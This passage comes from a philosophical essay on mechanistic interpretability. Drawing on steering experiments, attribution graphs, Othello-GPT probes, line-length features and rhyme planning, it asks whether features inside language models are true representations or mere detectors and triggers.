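One early-layer feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. A late-layer feature promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues strengthened the "hair" feature by a suitable amount, the model completed a sentence about what a woman saw by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. When they strengthened the "primary" feature a little, the model's text showed no sign of the concept, and when they strengthened it a lot, the model repeated the word "school".

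The repetition of "school" suggests that a feature with a low output score can still be used. Arad and colleagues observe that the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary". If so, later layers respond to the feature in a way that fits what it detects, because "school" often follows "primary". The output score misses this because it only checks whether the model produces the listed words themselves. Similarly, a feature for "contact" that scored fairly high on both measures made the model write "lenses". So the scores separate features close to the input from features close to the output, which isn't the same as separating unused detectors from used ones.

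Steering improved when Arad and colleagues used only features with high output scores. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly right relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues had published. But when Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment without selecting features, they already got higher scores than the published ones. Compared with this repetition, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of the larger model, and from 0.387 to 0.470, or about a fifth, in the other.

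Two papers from 2026 support different answers. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", for instance, got that label. Steering with features selected and labelled this way came close to the published score for a standard method of retraining a model, though it fell well short of asking the model in words. They also found the features "surprisingly causal" of their labels when they used only the parts of the procedure that rely on interpreting features. This weakens the idea that we can learn nothing about what a feature does from what it detects. However, they kept only the best matches between features and tags, so the result doesn't show how common such features are.

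*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the original finding. Across several steering methods and tasks, it found that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer a model towards it. It also found that features whose directions resemble a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. A sparse autoencoder often splits one concept among several features, so a researcher who picks only the top few may leave out others that have the same effect.

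The measurements suggest that what a feature detects is some evidence of what it does, but not reliable evidence. Features that detect a concept equally well can have very different effects. Arad and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen all used Gemma 2 models, which are small by current standards, so the proportions may differ in larger models.

### Turning Texas into California

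Neither score gives much information about features in the middle layers, where a model might be working out something that is neither in the input nor in the next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines such steps. In its best-known example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model could first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it could associate Dallas directly with Austin.

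The method has three stages.

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. As Grindrod explains, a sparse autoencoder tries to reproduce a layer's activity, while a transcoder takes what enters a step of the model's processing and tries to reproduce what comes out. Its features therefore tend to reflect what that step contributes.
2. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the predicted word. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
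3. They go back to the original model, change some of the features, and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

In the Dallas example, the graph contained features for Texas and features for naming a capital, which together favoured "Austin". It also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features roughly as they were.

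The researchers ran the same analysis on a sentence about Oakland, which is in California, and identified the features that took the place of the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is much better evidence of use than a probe or a high output score. The researchers had a specific prediction, and the new answer fits the label of the features they inserted. The answer also fits the question, because a push towards California alone would not favour its capital over Los Angeles or the word "California". The swap worked for Georgia, China, the Byzantine Empire and a Canadian province too, although the three from outside the United States needed a stronger push. Lindsey and colleagues thought these features might fit less naturally into the processing triggered by a question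 about an American state.

Their transcoder only approximates the model, and they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So although the Dallas example is a clear case of a model using what some of its features track, it doesn't show that most features work this way.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Philosophers have already drawn strong conclusions from interventions of this kind. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages and to pictures of it, and it reaches its highest levels only for this bridge. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a sceptic may still deny that the feature represents the bridge, on the grounds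 that any model that compresses text efficiently will contain states that correlate with whatever the text is about.

Beckmann and Queloz answer the sceptic with a steering experiment. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature is a causal lever that the system "actively exploits" in producing its output. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output, which the correlation alone did not show. It is less certain, for several reasons, that the system exploits the feature in normal operation.

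Triggers such as Ramsey's firing pin also have effects. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the model's false claim about itself also bears on another mark of concepts, that people can misapply them. But the researchers caused the false claim by forcing the feature on. Beckmann and Queloz have a better argument that doesn't depend on steering. They cite Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who hold that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them functions they can fail to carry out. That argument closely resembles Dretske's, and Ramsey would give the same reply to it.

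Another difficulty is that strong steering can push a model into states it never enters by itself. Grindrod points out that researchers often have to activate a feature beyond its usual level to get a noticeable effect, and that this often breaks the model. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers follow the instructions less well, whichever method they used. Suppose a feature's activity normally lies between 0 and 5, and a unit in a later layer responds to it only above 20. Steering the feature to 50, ten times its normal maximum, would make the unit respond, but that effect plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

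Keeping the feature within its normal range can still give misleading results, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023. Suppose a translation model has two units. Unit A is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later part of the model uses it. Unit B is 0 on all ordinary text, but would change the output if it became active. A researcher studies the direction that weights both units equally, (0.71, 0.71).

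- On French text the activity is (1, 0), so its strength along this direction is 0.71. On English text it is (−1, 0), and the strength is −0.71. The direction therefore detects French perfectly.
- To test whether the model uses it, the researcher gives an English text the strength that a French text would have. This means moving the activity by 1.41 along the direction, from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).
- Unit B is now active for the first time, and the output changes.

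The strength along the direction was normal throughout, but the researcher has activated a pathway that the model never uses. Deleting the direction from French text would be equally misleading, because it would leave the activity at (0.5, −0.5), again giving unit B an abnormal value. The researcher can find the mistake only by examining the two units separately.

The last difficulty concerns how researchers match a network with an explanation of what it computes. They often choose a mapping from the network's internal activity to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They then change the activity that corresponds to one step, such as "the state is Texas", and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed that algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly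 mild assumptions any network can be matched with any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on a task about who receives something in a short story. With a flexible enough mapping, the interventions had the predicted effects every time.

This is possible partly because different inputs usually produce different internal states in a network. A sufficiently complicated mapping can assign each state to whatever category the algorithm requires, so the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only simple mappings, such as single directions. This assumes that networks store information in such simple forms, a hypothesis that may not always hold.

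The Texas experiment is much less open to this objection. Its features are directions, and the transcoder found them without any information about states or capitals. But the researchers grouped features as "Texas" by hand, which left them some room for choice.

An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. If a sparse autoencoder splits one concept among several features, the model may still produce the same answer after one of them is deleted. The Dallas graph contained two routes to "Austin", so blocking only one might have left the answer unchanged, and a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use that route.

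### The same feature under different questions

Even the result of the swap from Texas to California is compatible with Ramsey's view, because the California features might only be triggers that make the word "Sacramento" more likely. Asking the model only for capitals can't settle this, since a trigger for "Sacramento" and an internal state that stands for California would give the same answer. Other questions about the state containing Dallas would distinguish them. The table shows the results expected after the swap under each hypothesis.

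| Question about the state | Answer without the swap | Features only detect | Features trigger "Sacramento" | Features stand for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is its capital? | Austin | Austin | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| What is its largest city? | Houston | Houston | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
| Which sea or ocean is it on? | Gulf of Mexico | Gulf of Mexico | Sacramento | Pacific Ocean |
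| Which country is south of it? | Mexico | Mexico | Sacramento | Mexico |

The last question is a useful check. If the features have the proposed content, the swap should not change the answer, but an intervention that merely disturbed the model would probably spoil it. Researchers should also vary the inputs. If the features stand for Texas, they should become active when the text mentions Houston or describes the state without naming it, and the swap should have the same kind of effect in each case.

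Lindsey and colleagues came close to this test with a different example. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in each language. When they instead replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar in meaning to "small". So the features for "small" led to different words depending on the question and the language, and each word fitted what the features are supposed to be about. This is hard to explain if the features just trigger a particular word.

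Ramsey could answer that the features are still relays, with separate connections to many later states of the network, and that features for the question decide which connection matters. The experiments do not rule this out as a description of the wiring. But each kind of question would then need its own relay, and it would be a coincidence that all the relays fit the same state or the same adjective unless training had shaped them around it. The more kinds of question the effects fit, including ones the researchers had not considered when labelling the features, the harder it is to explain the pattern without mentioning what the features are about.

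## Whether features form models and work without their triggers

A feature whose effects fit its label may still only relay a signal rather than represent anything. Two further kinds of evidence would count against this. The first would show that a set of features mirrors the structure of what it concerns, as the groove in Ramsey's car mirrors the track, and that the model uses this match. The second would show that the model uses features when the thing they stand for is absent, as a traveller uses a map before setting out.

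### A board state in a network trained on moves

The best-known evidence of the first kind comes from the board game Othello. Black and white take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as C4 and D6, with no description of the board or of discs changing colour. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

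Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe that could only weigh and add activations was wrong on at least 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer was wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. The stronger probe may still have computed part of the board itself.

Later researchers found a simpler code in which, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the network marks each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The pattern that marks a black disc before one move therefore marks a white disc before the next, which is why a simple probe for "black" did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), researchers read the board with simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

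Li and colleagues also edited the board state. Suppose it is black's turn, C4 holds a black disc, D4 holds a white one, and E4 is empty. Black may play E4 because this traps D4. If an experimenter changes the network's state for D4 from white to black, E4 should stop being a legal move, unless black can trap a disc along another line. Suppose also that D5 is white and D6 is empty. Before the edit, black couldn't trap D5 by playing D6. Afterwards, D4 and D6 would enclose D5, so the same edit should also make D6 a legal move.

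They made 1,000 edits that produced positions a legal game could reach and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. For each, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes for the reachable positions and 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Without the edits, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 mistakes for the same positions. In the 2023 follow-up, researchers changed the predictions just by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activity.

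A relay with a fixed effect could not produce these results. The state for D4 favours or rules out different moves depending on the states of other squares, and the fit extends to positions that cannot have occurred in training. Ramsey could accept the square states on the second of his two grounds, that a computation's inputs and outputs must stand for something, because a part of the network works out legal moves only if its inputs stand for squares. It is harder for him to accept the board as a structural representation. The network may encode the fact that D4 is next to E4 only in the weights that combine their states, and Ramsey classes such know-how as tacit. Li and colleagues found that their probes' directions for neighbouring squares form a rough grid, but a jumbled grid also appeared in the random network, and they didn't test whether the network uses the grid.

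Morgan requires less, and on his view each state already mirrors what it detects, because it covaries with the condition of a square and guides the network's predictions. The causal condition he takes from Gallistel is less obviously met, since no physical board existed. But anything that generates legal games has to keep track of the board, so the board influenced the moves that the network read. Shea could point out that training stabilised legal predictions across a huge range of games, and that a wrong state for one square would explain an illegal prediction. He also requires that a system's tasks involve something beyond its inputs and outputs, which is easier to satisfy if legality depends on a board than if it is only a pattern in strings of moves.

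### Local rules

Researchers have since disputed whether Othello-GPT holds a model of the board or a collection of local rules. For example, a rule might be that if a player has just played C4, D4 holds an opponent's disc and E4 holds the player's own, then the disc on D4 becomes the player's. Many rules of this kind could reproduce most boards without any general procedure for trapping discs. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a simple probe could read the board even from a one-layer version of the network. A single layer has little room to replay a game move by move, so the result fits the idea that the network adds up many pieces of local evidence.

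Local rules explain how the network arrives at the board state. They compete with the board model only if they lead directly from past moves to the next move. A board state built from many local rules is still a model if later steps use it as one. Li and colleagues changed the network's board state while leaving the record of moves alone, and the predictions followed the changed board, so the later steps do use it.

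There is some evidence that Othello networks use only part of the board state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) retrained such networks to write out the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but a wrong board could allow exactly the same next moves as the right one. For example, two positions might differ only in who owns a disc that affects no currently available move. Training a network on next moves does little to make it distinguish them. This fits badly with the claim that the network has a full model of the game, but it is consistent with Shea's view that a state's content extends only as far as the explanation of success requires. The result therefore bears more on what the network represents than on whether it represents anything.

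### Orbits without mechanics

In their main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted them well. Newton's theory explains such paths by a force that depends on the two masses and falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, they trained it a little further on the forces themselves. A network that already computed with forces should have needed few examples, but this one did badly. The formulas that best fitted its answers were not Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

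The experiment undermines the common inference that a network has an internal model of whatever produces its data because it predicts that data accurately. Poldrack's argument from generalisation is one version of this inference. The network predicted orbits that were not in its training data, yet it didn't behave as if it had learned the mechanics.

The experiment does not rule out every kind of internal model. Before Newton, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses without a law of force, and a network could likewise predict positions from the shape of a path. Its states might mirror positions and speeds but not help with forces. Further training also tests what a network learns easily, which is only indirect evidence about the states it already uses.

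Ramsey, Morgan and Shea could all accept this outcome. Ramsey has always held that a network's success does not settle whether it contains representations. Morgan and Shea would look for states that track the planet's position and guide the prediction. Shea would deny that any state represents force if force plays no part in explaining the network's success.

### Counting characters along a curve

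The clearest evidence about the relation between detectors and models comes from the task of predicting line breaks. Much of the text that language models read, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to compare the length of the line so far with the usual width and with the length of the next word. But it receives words and pieces of words as numbers, without their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this task.

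Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65, so usually about two are active at once. The ranges widen as the count grows. Each feature on its own is a clear example of a detector, and Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells in the rat hippocampus.

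They then averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a single twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features mark positions along this curve, and their relative strengths locate the positions in between. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted these six dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting anything else. When they replaced the activity for the actual count, 42, with the activity typical of other counts, they could change whether the model broke the line.

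A simplified version shows what the curve is for. Suppose the model placed counts and line widths around the same circle, with 5 degrees for each character. A count of 42 would lie at 210 degrees and a width of 50 at 250. One step in the model could turn every count by 40 degrees, then use the cosine of the angle between the turned count and the width to measure how well they line up.

| Count | Width | Count after turning | Angle from width | Match |
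|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | 160° | 90° | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 190° | 60° | 0.5 |
| 42 | 50 | 250° | 0° | 1 |
| 62 | 70 | 350° | 0° | 1 |

The match is perfect whenever 8 characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored counts as lengths along a straight line, the same kind of step could only multiply count by width, and the product would not peak at the right place. A circle with 5-degree steps would start to repeat after 72 characters, so the curve needs more room, which the extra dimensions provide. Gurnee and colleagues found that parts of the model called attention heads turn the real curve in this way. Several heads work together, each with a different offset, and their combined output estimates the space left more finely. Later in the model, the estimate of the space left and the length of the next word lie along roughly perpendicular directions, so a straight line separates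 the words that fit from those that don't.

The model's answer depends on the distances between the states for different counts, rather than on features that trigger a line break whenever the count reaches a fixed value. The test that separates the rat's map from the thermostat would be to shuffle the points, so that each count kept its own point but neighbouring counts no longer lay side by side. Every point would be as good a detector as before, but no single rotation would line up counts with widths, and the model would break lines in the wrong places. Gurnee and colleagues did not run this test, but their account of the attention heads predicts this result.

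The study therefore supports half of Morgan's argument. The same states in the language model detect counts and mirror their order, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the ten features and the curve as two views of the same object. But the study also shows why Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's distinction is worth keeping, since using one feature's activity differs from using its place among the others. Whether the states here act as detectors or as a model depends on how they are used, and they can be used in both ways.

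Ramsey has good reason to accept the curve. As with the groove, explaining the model's success requires mentioning that relations among the states match relations among the things they stand for. The curve, like the groove, works only while the system is moving along what it tracks, in this case a line of text.

Shea also gets an error with an explanation. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@" into the passage without changing the length of the line. The heads that normally attend to the last line break now also attended to these characters, and the model no longer reliably predicted the break. In records of software changes, the characters mark a new section, and it can make sense to start counting from them. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mostly symbols from code. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the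 model may have misapplied something it had learned and so misjudged the length of the line. Anyone can check the length of a line, so there is a clear standard for calling the count wrong, whereas the only standard for a worn gun's firing pin is what the gun ought to do.

### Planning a rhyme

Offline use is harder to find in this example, because the characters being counted are in the text. Poetry is a better case, because a poet may choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. In the study that included the swap from Texas to California, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar. At the line break after the first line of a couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers could change how the second line ended by suppressing the features for one word and activating those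 for another. The same change at other positions in the text had no effect.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) later showed that the planned word also affects the words before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "coming fight", and a state for "fight" was already present at the start of that line. Swapping it for the state for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The change to "morning" is more interesting, because that word is not part of the rhyme and makes sense only as preparation for "light".

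It is not clear how common this is. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict test, which counts a state as a plan only if it helps to cause both the planned word and an earlier word that prepares for it. Some models passed in simple cases, where a state for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a". With couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large models seldom planned far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested more than ten sizes of model from three families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it causally. The other models are another example of networks carrying information without using it as one would expect. By contrast, *What's the plan?* used simpler methods and found that steering could manipulate the rhyme across the models tested. Steering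 can create an effect that a model would not normally produce, so this does not settle how often the models plan unaided.

A Ramseyan might describe the "fight" state as a relay with two outputs, one that makes "coming" more likely now and one that makes "fight" more likely later. That description fits a single couplet, but it fits less well if the same kind of state can prepare for its word in lines that need different preparation. Morgan would not need to choose, since he already accepts that plants anticipate the sunrise overnight, and on his view anticipating a rhyme is no more mental merely because it happens early.

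For Shea and Yetman, the difficulty is the kind of content a plan has. The character count represents how things are, while a planned rhyme specifies how the line should end. If the line ends differently, the plan has failed, but it wasn't false. Yetman explicitly limits his four conditions to states that represent how things are, so a planned rhyme would need a separate account. That account could still use success as the standard, because a plan succeeds if it leads to a line that rhymes and makes sense.

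### States that many tasks can use

In the July 2026 study, the researchers looked beyond rhymes for states that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in its activity made that word more likely, now or later, on average over a thousand passages. The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. These directions describe a region that the researchers call the J-space. They found that it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

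Several results resemble the test that the Texas example left unfinished, which is to make one swap and then ask several different questions. The researchers replaced the state for France with the state for China and gave the model prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to fit China. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each kind. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original state was weak, so the model may keep small numbers in some other form that this method misses.

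The successes are what one would expect of an internal state that stands for a country, but the failures mean one cannot claim that all such states work this way.

A second experiment compared two uses of the same information. The researchers gave passages with lines of fixed width to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and set it three tasks.

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Answer | Answer after swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties |
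|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Absent | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
| Say how many characters the line has | Present | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Present | F | S |

The last row rules out a simple trigger, since the model never writes a number there. The state for a count in the forties led to "F" only because the question asked for a first letter. In the first row, the model needs a count to break lines, but it keeps that count somewhere the swap doesn't reach, apparently in a form used only for that task. When a question calls for the count, a second form becomes available for whatever the question requires.

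This is the closest any experiment comes to Ramsey's distinction between causing something and informing it. Ramsey could treat the count used for line breaks as a complicated relay, though the curve makes that less attractive. He could treat the count in the J-space as informing later processes, because its effects depend on which of them uses it. Rupert meant his edge-detecting cell, which could contribute to putting down a cup or barricading a door, to have the same flexibility. Shea doesn't need the distinction, since both forms of the count explain success at some task. Morgan could say that it marks a difference in how sophisticated the states are, and perhaps begins to answer the question he left open about what makes some representations more mental than a plant's clock.

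However, the researchers picked out these directions by their average effect on the model's words, so we should expect them to affect what the model reports. Their effect on reasoning that the model never reports is better evidence. For example, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but with "6" when the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". In 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

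Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers another explanation in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). When a model names the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with that of a capital and arrive at Paris without identifying France. If so, swapping the country should be no more effective than swapping the answer at the same stage. In the original study, swapping the intermediate idea, such as the country, took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which is evidence that the model identifies the country first. Nanda repeated the main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and confirmed the central claims, but on some prompts he found the two swaps about equally effective. So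 the explanation he rejects in general may be right in some cases.

### What "absent" means when the only input is text

A language model may resemble Clark's holidaymaker, who counts the windows of her New York apartment while in Rome. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. States for "orange" and "lemon" appeared as it copied, although the sentence didn't mention fruit.

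But the instruction mentioned fruit. A language model can look back at its whole input at every step, so the instruction remained as available as the sentence it was copying. If the state for "orange" detects talk of fruit, its trigger was present throughout. If it stands for oranges themselves, they were absent, but they are also absent whenever the model reads about them, so every feature about the world would pass the test automatically. The ordinary test for offline use therefore gives no useful answer for a system that receives only text, because the result seems to depend on what one already thinks the state is about.

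The Othello experiments also show this. When Li and colleagues edited the state of a square in the network's activations at only one layer, the next layer partly restored the original state. Unlike a rat remembering a maze, the network still had the record of moves available, so they had to repeat the edit at each later layer.

The woman in Rome isn't free of triggers either, since somebody may have asked her how many windows she has. Her case is interesting because the question neither resembles the windows nor contains the answer. She has to produce a state that fits the apartment and then use it. For a language model, the comparable test is whether a state becomes active because a task needs it, when the passage alone would not have activated it. The July 2026 study includes a clean version of this test, in which the model read the same passage after two different questions. When it was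 asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but no state for "adjective" appeared in the J-space while it read. When it was asked what part of speech the next word would be, the state appeared. Since the passage was identical, nothing in it could account for the difference.

The question is still text, so if any response to input counts as triggering, the question and the passage triggered the state together. By that standard, human memory and planning would usually be triggered too. A more useful standard is how much happens between the trigger and the state, and whether the state is then used for different purposes. The count meets this standard fairly well, since it appears only when someone asks for it and leads to a number for one question and a letter for another. The ten features for line length meet it less well, although they form a better map.
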